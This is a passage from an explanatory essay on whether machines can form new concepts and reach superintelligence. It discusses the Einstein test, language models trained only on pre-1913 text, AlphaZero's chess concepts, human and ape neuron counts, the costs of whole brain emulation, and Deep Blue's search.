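One of their objections concerns the melody. A device that runs through a single fixed sequence allows many readings, but a computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it didn't receive. If a chess program's opponent moves a bishop instead of a knight, the program's internal states change to match. Reading those states as share prices would require prices that changed in step with every move the opponent might have made, and no real market does that. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar reply in the 1990s to earlier arguments that any physical object could count as running any program. Lerchner answers that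 even for a working mechanism, someone outside it has to decide which physical differences count.

The point about logic gates also seems to apply to brains. A neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, regardless of what the thought it contributes to is about. Lerchner replies that in a living organism the experience is itself a physical state, with physical effects. Functionalists would say that this assumes what the argument is meant to prove. They can object similarly to the fourth step, which comes close to settling the matter by definition. If having a concept means feeling something, then a machine without feelings has no concepts, but that does not imply any limit on what it can discover.

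The two sides disagree much less about behaviour. Chalmers also imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. He found it implausible that the person's consciousness would fade while their behaviour stayed the same. Lerchner thinks the replacement would remove the living processes that consciousness requires, but does not argue that the person would become worse at physics.

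Evolution also suggests that invention does not require a conscious inventor. The eye evolved through natural selection among an enormous number of variations, without any concept of light. A machine that designed something as good as an eye by similar trial and error would have outdone human engineers, even if it had formed no concepts.

### Learning from action

Evolution involved no feelings, but it drew on plenty of data from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the chess and Go program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that AI now needs this kind of data. They expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations. The rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam scores or a patient's heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of the agent's answer. The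 proposal does not require the agent to feel anything.

In Silver and Sutton's version of the pre-Newtonian thought experiment, a model that learned to imitate human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. With reasoning from 1,000 years ago it might refer to God, and with reasoning from 300 years ago it might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these by making predictions, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent must do the same to overturn mistaken human ideas.

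If data from acting is enough to form new concepts, developers can supply more of it with robots, automated laboratories and simulated worlds. If felt experience is necessary, they need a new kind of physical machine, which no one knows how to design.

Simulated worlds are the fastest source of such data, because thousands of copies of an agent can act in them at once. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* objects that an accurate simulation first requires a lot of real-world data. Chess avoids this problem because its rules describe the game completely, but no one has a complete description of a living cell or a national economy. A simulator can reveal unnoticed consequences of known laws, but it can't contain a law that its builders didn't know and their data didn't reflect.

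Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. Where good simulators exist, agents can gather more data by using more computing power, but a machine would still have to test its new concepts against the physical world. The need for such tests is a serious objection to the idea that computation alone is enough. It supports the case for real-world data but leaves open whether felt experience is also necessary.

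### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of whether a machine can make a conceptual breakthrough. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes the test, now known as the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out something like general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Hassabis said a system that passed would be a general intelligence.

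The cut-off date makes the test somewhat easier than it sounds. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that, within a small region, no experiment can tell gravity from acceleration, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. The system would still have to connect the two and find the right equations. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests an earlier cut-off, 1905, with special relativity as the target. That theory required physicists to give up the intuition that time passes at the same rate for everyone. The paper expresses doubt that language models could make such a discovery, because they recombine what they have learned and this one required abandoning the existing framework.

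Tom Zahavy, another DeepMind researcher, gives the most detailed version of this objection in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein could not have found general relativity by induction, because he had very few relevant observations to generalise from. He could not have deduced it either, because deduction starts from axioms, and he was still looking for the axioms. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them. The paper's proposed solution is to give AI systems physically consistent world models, which also calls for data, because these are learned simulations that combine images and other sensory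 data with text.

"Structurally incapable" is a strong claim. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the limit as still under debate, because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, a Google AI system. Such systems can suggest, for example, that a drug for one disease might treat another. This is abduction in the ordinary sense, since it proposes a new explanation or mechanism. But it uses existing concepts of drugs and diseases, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim about axioms.

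### Models trained only on old text

Researchers cannot run the Einstein test by telling a current model to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it bears on a question only indirectly. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces one such model, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others by the average number of bits each needs to encode a byte of text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

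| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Bits per byte, text before cut-off | Bits per byte, text after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | 1.671 | 2.254 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.650 | 1.960 |

All five models predict later text less well than earlier text, as they should if the cut-offs work. But these averages can't rule out stray modern documents in the training data, because a handful could teach a model an important fact while barely changing its average.

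The closest thing to an Einstein test so far is Machina Mirabilis, a project for which Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about whether AI can achieve breakthroughs like Einstein's, reports the results. Hla described to the model some of the evidence that led to modern physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. At one point the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. It failed most of the time, usually imitating the phrasing of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

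Even the one good answer depended partly on modern physics. According to its online description, one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, received extra training on physics texts and then reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. Someone who knew how physics later developed chose those observations, whereas physicists in 1900 had to decide for themselves which of many oddities deserved years of work. 张 identifies this kind of judgement as a weakness of current AI, and Hla's set-up did not test it.

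The largest model in the table is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did not test on relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, they instead tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers existed could learn to program. They showed the models a few examples of Python functions and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some, but every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The models improved slowly as training compute increased, but remained far behind models trained on the web.

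Success and failure are both hard to interpret in such experiments. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later facts can enter the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. If Talkie had produced a result from modern physics, researchers would have to check whether the result was already in that data.

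If Talkie fails to discover general relativity, that may only mean that the model is small and its data poor. Computers had to transcribe the old books from scans, and Levine and colleagues found that conventional software made so many errors that a model learned only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Training Talkie on its 260 billion fragments of text took about 2 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each fragment. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are roughly a thousand times higher. A model of Talkie's size would fail to discover general relativity even without an abstraction barrier.

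Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion fragments of old text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. No one would have expected that system to invent a theory of gravity, even with modern physics textbooks to learn from. Unless developers find ways to make models learn more from less data, there may never be enough text from before 1911 to run the Einstein test on a model as capable as today's best.

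### Accurate predictions without a theory

An artificial world can avoid leaks, because no book contains its laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes placing AI systems in such worlds and checking whether they can invent simple theories to explain them. The paper suggests that if the systems succeeded there but made no comparable advance in real physics, part of the problem might be physics itself, because the undiscovered theories might be too complex or impossible to test.

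Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tried something similar with Newton's law of gravity. They gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed this law, and hoped the model would infer it. According to 张, the model did learn something, but it came up with a different, incorrect law for each system. So a model given data about a world does not automatically form the concept that unifies the data. But the model could not move a planet to see what would happen, so the experiment does not test what Silver and Sutton propose.

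Agents that can run experiments have a similar weakness. *EurekaBench* (2026) contains 26 long research tasks from fields such as neuroscience, chemistry and plasma physics. In one, an agent runs a series of experiments to find a law for how ice shelves flow. The benchmark measures whether the agent's proposed mechanism respects known scientific constraints, how accurately it predicts, and how many scientific insights it supports from an expert-verified list of 306. The agents predicted more accurately than human scientists but fell far short of them in insights.

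This seems consistent with the abstraction barrier, but there are other explanations. *EurekaBench* describes the agents as fixated on improving their predictions, and training with different rewards might change that. The list of insights also includes only those that human experts recognise, so an agent that predicted well by finding a useful but unfamiliar concept would get little credit for it. Researchers would have to look inside the system to rule that out.

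### New concepts in chess

Lisa Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, which had learned chess through self-play. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity, and they searched for patterns that AlphaZero used and people did not:

1. They took positions in which stronger and weaker versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and looked for patterns that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected.
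2. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed a given pattern. They kept the pattern only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They discarded patterns that they could reconstruct as easily from human games as from AlphaZero's own games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first looked for the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in a second set, and then tried a third set involving the same concepts. Their scores rose between the first set and the third from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

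The sets contained only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest of these gains was one extra correct answer and the largest was five. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. But all four grandmasters improved, and their difficulty with the first set suggests that the ideas were unfamiliar even to some of the best players in the world.

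If these patterns count as concepts, AlphaZero formed new ones without human examples and, as far as anyone can tell, without feeling anything. Someone who agrees with Lerchner could reply that the patterns became concepts only when the grandmasters understood them. But AlphaZero was already using them to choose its moves, so their usefulness did not depend on anyone's understanding. The study is weaker evidence on whether people could follow every concept a machine might form, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts they could teach to a weaker program, which would tend to remove the hardest ones to learn.

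Chess is a limited test because the rules are given. People had already divided the game into squares, pieces and legal moves, which is the work Lerchner assigns to the mapmaker. AlphaZero could also play as many games as its computers allowed, and every game ended in a clear result. Learning chess didn't require deciding what to measure or checking whether the rules were wrong. Einstein had to ask what it means for two events to happen at the same time, which earlier physicists had taken as given.

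### Three levels of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help to show where the disagreement lies. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted framework, as when a chess player discovers a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the framework, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometry without Euclid's rule about parallel lines is a standard example.

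Lerchner grants that machines can reproduce the combining of ideas, and the AlphaZero study is good evidence that they can explore. The dispute is about transformation. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier, a result Mullainathan places near the border of transformation. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers it a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not rely on brute-force search. He adds that it still drew together ideas from the existing literature and made no sudden leap like Einstein's.

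The line between exploration and transformation depends on how one describes the framework. General relativity transformed physics, but Einstein built it with a geometry that others had developed decades earlier. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation, considers every possible program, so its framework already contains any theory that a computer can express. It would find even a revolutionary theory by exploring. On this view, transformation is exploration of a very large space, and a real machine needs data and good shortcuts to search it.

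Anyone who thinks that transformation is something more should be able to say what a machine would have to do to demonstrate it. A convincing case would be a machine that found a new quantity in raw measurements and used it to predict something no human theory could. A defender of the abstraction barrier might still object that engineers had chosen the sensors and divided their signals into numbers. That objection would preserve the barrier, but the barrier would no longer limit what machines can achieve.

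## Evidence from brains and brain emulation

Humans are a precedent for minds with concepts that other minds can't grasp. Chimpanzees can't do algebra, and nobody expects them to learn it with more time. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace gave a chimpanzee named Nim an unusually good chance to learn language. Nim lived with people and learned about 125 signs, but Terrace concluded that Nim never combined them into real sentences. Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence is a mind that surpasses ours in the way ours surpass those of chimpanzees. Whether engineers could build one by making a system larger depends partly on what separates human brains from those of other apes.

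### The human brain as a large primate brain

Many neuroscientists used to think that the human brain was an exception to the rules that other mammals' brains follow, because it is about seven times heavier than expected for a mammal of our size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this idea by counting brain cells. She describes the method in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, an interview by MIRI, an AI research institute. Her laboratory turns a preserved brain into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stains them and counts a sample under a microscope. Each brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the count gives the number of cells.

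Brains of similar size can contain very different numbers of neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times heavier, because the neurons get bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times heavier. By the primate rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain should have about 93 billion neurons. The human average is 86 billion, close to what would be expected for a primate brain that large.

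| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) | – |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,000–5,000 g | 257 billion | under 6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but only about a third as many in its cortex. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that 97.5% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, perhaps because the trunk needs fine control. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the number of neurons in the cortex probably limits what an animal can do, provided that the cerebellum has enough neurons to support them.

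Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which Herculano-Houzel suggests could account for what looks like a jump in ability. Neurons work in combination, so ability might grow exponentially with their number or rise sharply once a brain passes some threshold. If so, more of the same kind of tissue produced new kinds of ability, and the two columns of the earlier table, "more of the same" and "different in kind", would describe stages of a single process.

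In the comparison with apes, "more" means a larger single brain. Three chimpanzees together have about 84 billion neurons, nearly as many as one person, but they can't do algebra. The comparison therefore supports building larger networks much more than running many copies of a small one.

### Whether size explains the difference

The cell counts are less certain than their wide use suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) points out that the human average comes from only four men's brains, so the true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with no clear relation between a brain's weight and its number of neurons. Nobody has explained the gap between the two studies. But even 67 billion is more than twice the number predicted for a chimpanzee,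 so the difference between the species remains despite the uncertainty.

A better objection is that human and ape brains differ in more than size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to figures in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues counted prefrontal neurons instead of measuring area and found no relative expansion in humans, as Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports. Both findings could be true if the human prefrontal cortex is bigger mainly because its neurons are further apart or have longer branches, and longer branches might matter for cognition. Herculano-Houzel accepts that the relative size of regions and the wiring between them contribute to human cognition. Her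 prediction also fits the parts of the brain less well than the whole, since the primate rule predicts 25 billion neurons in the human cortex and the actual number is 16 billion.

Genetics gives some support to the idea of simple enlargement. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to fetal growth that continues into early infancy, after evolution altered the activity of a few regulatory genes, but notes that some parts grew more than others.

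Only one living species has crossed Herculano-Houzel's proposed threshold, so researchers can't separate the effect of size from everything else that changed in the same lineage. Gorillas have roughly three times as many neurons as baboons but did not develop language. The threshold could explain why, but no one predicted where it would be. The evidence makes it plausible that enlarging a brain can produce new kinds of ability, but it doesn't show that enlargement alone was enough.

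The human brain is unlikely to be near any limit. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel calculates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. A human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts, which is a quarter of the body's energy. She thinks that our ancestors could get this much energy only once they cooked their food. A large data centre draws millions of times as much power. In a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom describes humans as probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. In his view, getting there first doesn't mean that we are especially well suited to it.

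### Culture or brain design

A rival explanation is that most of the human advantage comes from culture. A person who grew up alone on an island would not invent algebra, or probably even a good fishing net. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 while relying on nardoo for food, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had human brains but lacked knowledge that had taken generations to accumulate.

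Experiments with small children support the same conclusion. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well on social tasks, such as copying a solution or working out what someone intended. This suggests that humans' first advantage is a talent for learning from each other, and that much of their later advantage in reasoning comes from what they learn.

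Bostrom replies that isolated hunter-gatherer bands of perhaps a few dozen people still have skills far beyond those of any group of apes. Membership in a huge modern society can't explain this difference, so he attributes much of it to better brains. He concedes in a note that the example is hard to interpret, because even an isolated band inherits language and techniques from earlier generations.

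Better evidence for Bostrom's side comes from Nicaragua. Deaf children who met at new schools there in the late 1970s had no shared sign language but created one within a few years, and younger children who joined them made its grammar richer. The chimpanzee Nim, by contrast, didn't acquire language even though teachers surrounded him with it. Human brains seem to be necessary for human culture, but they don't fully explain its achievements. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and their close relatives had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the modern range. Our own species is around 300,000 years old, but it took up farming only in roughly the last 12,000 years and later invented calculus without another tripling in brain size.

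If brain design was decisive for human success, a larger or better model could have abilities that no number of smaller ones has. If accumulated culture was decisive, machines could gain a similar advantage by storing and sharing discoveries faster than people do. It seems that both mattered, in sequence. A change in brains made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the later advances while brains hardly changed. A machine that can read already has access to the results of that culture.

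### Differences between individual people

Brains vary much less among people than across species, yet people's intellectual achievements vary enormously. Einstein's neurons were not noticeably faster or more numerous than other people's. Bostrom thinks a dull person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" when compared with the full range of possible minds. If small differences in brain design can separate an average physics student from Einstein, modest changes to a machine's design might have large effects without additional hardware.

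Brain size explains little of this variation. Herculano-Houzel cites research that found no significant correlation between brain size and general cognitive ability within families. Later studies with more participants found a weak one. In a 2015 meta-analysis, the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues put the correlation across individuals at about 0.24, which would account for roughly 6% of the variance in test scores. Differences in mathematical ability between people come mostly from finer brain structure and learning.

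However, achievements can exaggerate differences in ability. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argues that James Watson and Francis Crick became famous for discovering the structure of DNA although several rivals were close behind and would have found it within months. Einstein may be different, since it is less clear that anyone else was close to general relativity. The same commenter thinks adding scientists has hardly increased the number of great discoveries, while others reply that earlier generations had already made the easy ones.

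Specific deficits are better evidence about differences in kind. Some people with normal hearing and intelligence can't recognise a familiar tune, and others can't recognise faces. They can work around the problem, for instance by recognising a friend's coat, but effort doesn't give them the missing ability. Bostrom takes such cases as evidence that the brain has specialised circuits for some tasks. There may be useful circuits that no human has. A machine with something like a visual system for high-dimensional data might immediately see patterns that a statistician would take a week to establish or would never notice.

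### How to copy a brain

An accurate emulation of a whole brain would include whatever makes human brains special, so its builders would not need to know what that is. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation, which has to match only outward behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

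Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work in roughly these steps:

1. **Recording.** While the animal is alive, researchers measure the activity of as many neurons as they can, using electrodes or molecules that glow when a neuron is active. They may also switch particular neurons on or off to see how others respond.
2. **Scanning.** After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In a newer method, they swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the connections.
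3. **Reconstruction.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
4. **Simulation.** Programmers give every neuron and connection equations for how it responds to signals, and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings.
5. **Checking.** Researchers compare the model with recordings they held back. They also connect it to a simulated or robotic body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

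Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done, not that it match the brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences soon grow large, and real brains are also noisy.

### How much computing power an emulation needs

The 2008 roadmap gives several estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which AI Impacts (2015) reproduces. A model that tracks only the electrical pulses between neurons would need about 10^18 operations per second. For instance, if a brain has 10^15 connections and the program updates each one a thousand times a second, using one operation per update, the total is 10^18. A model that also follows the electrical state of each neuron's many parts would need about 10^22, and one that tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells would need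 about 10^25.

The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest because nobody knows how much detail matters. A computer can run an old video game without modelling the electrons in the original console, because engineers designed the chips so that only the ones and zeros affect the game. Brains evolved under no pressure to separate computation from physical detail so cleanly. If thought depends on slow chemical changes inside cells, a model of the pulses alone will be inaccurate, however fast it runs.

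The level of detail also determines when an emulation becomes affordable. The roadmap projected from the trend in supercomputers that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the simplest model in 2019, the middle one in 2033 and the most detailed in 2044. The 2019 date was too early, since the first machine to perform 10^18 operations per second on the standard test began work in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

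Memory may now be a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single leading chip can supply, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what that chip has. With the same figures per neuron, emulating a human brain would take a few hundred chips at most for the arithmetic and about 4,500 to 9,000 to hold the data. Human neurons probably have more connections than mouse neurons, so the real number would be higher.

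### What researchers have emulated so far

By late 2025, progress was greatest in the smallest animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | about 300 | Complete, in about ten versions | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for the adult brain | Predict the roles of circuits for feeding and grooming |
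| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Scanned, with corrections under way | Follow a moving visual pattern, as real larvae do |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Imitate patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Test whether computers can handle the scale, with simplified neurons |

Even the successes are partial. No team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch individual pulses. The figure is about half in the worm, and slower methods cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

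The cost of mapping neurons has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the expense has been human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map by hand another $7–21 billion. AI is now taking over much of that correction.

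A complete map of the brain would still not show how it learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo written in 2026, notes that most models have fixed connections. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory. To emulate learning, researchers would need to know how each type of connection changes over hours and days. The methods that show single connections in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't observe the same connection twice. This matters for superintelligence because a copy of a brilliant scientist that forgot each result within minutes could not do research, however fast it ran.

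The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human brain emulation is a few decades away. The memo quotes Schons's estimate that a first convincing mouse model will arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer.

### A thousandfold speedup or a thousand copies

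Suppose researchers solve all of this and emulate a mathematician, who gets one week to work on a problem. The problem is in an unfamiliar field that takes five years to learn. After that, the mathematician could try many approaches, each taking a week.

At a thousand times human speed, the emulation experiences about 19 years in a week. It learns the field in less than two days and then tries about 740 approaches, using what it learns from each failure to choose the next. A thousand copies at normal speed do as much thinking in total, but each has only a week, which isn't enough to get beyond the first chapters of the textbook.

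The result changes if the mathematician already knew the field before the scan. The thousand copies can then try a thousand approaches in the week, as many as the fast emulation. But they have to start them all at once, so no copy can learn from another's failure. The copies do better when the work involves the outside world. A colleague who takes ten minutes to answer a question keeps the fast emulation waiting for what feels like a week, and a one-day laboratory test feels like nearly three years. A thousand copies could run a thousand tests side by side, if they had the equipment.

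The fast emulation would also be hard to build. A program that updates an emulated brain every thousandth of a second would have to update it every millionth of a second to run a thousand times faster. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, and signals between thousands of chips take longer because they pass through switches. The 2026 memo puts the practical limit at about five times human speed, which would give the mathematician five weeks of thought in the week. It estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 leading AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A thousand copies would therefore cost between $3 billion and $13 billion for the week.

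Both versions would have human limitations. The fast emulation would have to stay interested in one problem for 19 years, and it would forget much of its early work unless it took notes. The copies would share the same education and habits, so they might all want to try the same approach first.

### Copying without understanding

Engineers would have to change the emulation to improve on the mathematician, and building it would not necessarily have taught them how. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires only a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Engineers would not need to know why a piece of cortex has the structure it does. Similarly, someone can copy a chess program onto a new computer without knowing how it chooses its moves, but they can't make it play better without that knowledge.

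Emulation is attractive as a route to human-level AI because it replaces the deep scientific problem of understanding intelligence with an enormous amount of measurement. But without that understanding, emulation might stop at the human level. A finished copy of a mathematician's brain would be a list of trillions of connection strengths, with nothing to indicate which of them made the mathematician good at algebra.

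An emulation would, however, be exceptionally useful for experiments. Researchers could save its state, alter one circuit, give both versions the same test and undo any harmful change. They could also record every neuron, which no one can do in a living brain. Evolution improved brains by trial and error, and engineers could improve emulations the same way much faster, even without understanding how they work.

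Some of the most promising changes would still be slow to test. Evolution enlarged the human brain by changing how it grows, so the added neurons developed and learned along with the rest. Neurons added to an adult emulation would have no useful connections. To test a larger brain properly, researchers would need a model of brain growth, which a scan of an adult doesn't provide, and would have to give each version something like an upbringing. An upbringing that takes a human twenty years would take four years at five times human speed.

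### Whether emulation is necessary

Progress in AI is strong evidence that machines don't need to copy brains to outperform people. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of its roughly 300 neurons. By November 2026, AI systems that don't emulate brains had proved mathematical conjectures that human experts had failed to prove for decades. The artificial neurons in these systems are loosely based on biological ones, but their connections weren't copied from a brain. Many of the systems learned from human writing, so their success doesn't show how much a machine needs human examples.

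Superintelligence requires skill in almost every domain, not just mathematics. People might still have some ability that only a close copy of a brain can reproduce. Learning continually from daily life is a candidate, because today's AI models are weak at it. But current brain models can't do it at all, and both kinds of model lack good learning rules. Someone who discovered such rules could try them in an artificial network without waiting for a scan of a human brain.

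Emulation matters more as an argument that human-level AI is possible. If the brain is a physical system that a computer can model, then some program has human-level intelligence, and a sufficiently patient civilisation could find it by copying the brain, even if every other approach to AI failed. That doesn't make copying the quickest or cheapest approach. The 2026 memo forecasts that an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human for the same thinking, and orders of magnitude more than AI.

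Superintelligent AI is also likely to arrive before the first emulated human. In the memo's scenario, a superintelligent AI sets out to emulate a human brain. Software problems such as tracing neurons would largely disappear, but cultured neurons would still need months to mature, and the AI would have to test the method on mice before it scanned a person. The memo's estimates for these stages add up to between seven and twenty months.

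## Experiments with and without human examples

Board games provide the clearest evidence on how much a machine needs human examples, because researchers can train one program on human games and another without any, then play them against each other and count the wins. The best-known programs learned to judge positions in very different ways.

| Program | Source of its judgement | Hardware during play | Best-known result |
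|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Over 8,000 features designed by people | 480 chess chips | Beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol at Go 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play only, in three games | 4 TPUs | Beat the chess program Stockfish 28–0, with 72 draws |

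TPUs are chips that Google designed for running neural networks.

### How Deep Blue beat Kasparov

IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, to "brute force computing power" and gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. The engineers' account, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), gives an average of 126 million for the match's longer searches, with speeds near 200 million in quiet positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second. The machine therefore examined about 60 million times as many positions per second as Kasparov. It won the six-game match by one point.

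Even at that speed, Deep Blue would have needed around 850 years to examine every way for each side to play six moves. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35^12, or about 3 × 10^18, such sequences. Deep Blue searched to roughly that depth in three minutes by using alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already found. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions to examine to about the square root of the full number, which here is a few billion.

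Campbell and colleagues also made the search deliberately uneven because, in their view, strong players can calculate "well beyond the depth reachable by a uniform searcher of any conceivable speed". They gave up one move of depth for each side so that the machine could follow forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further.

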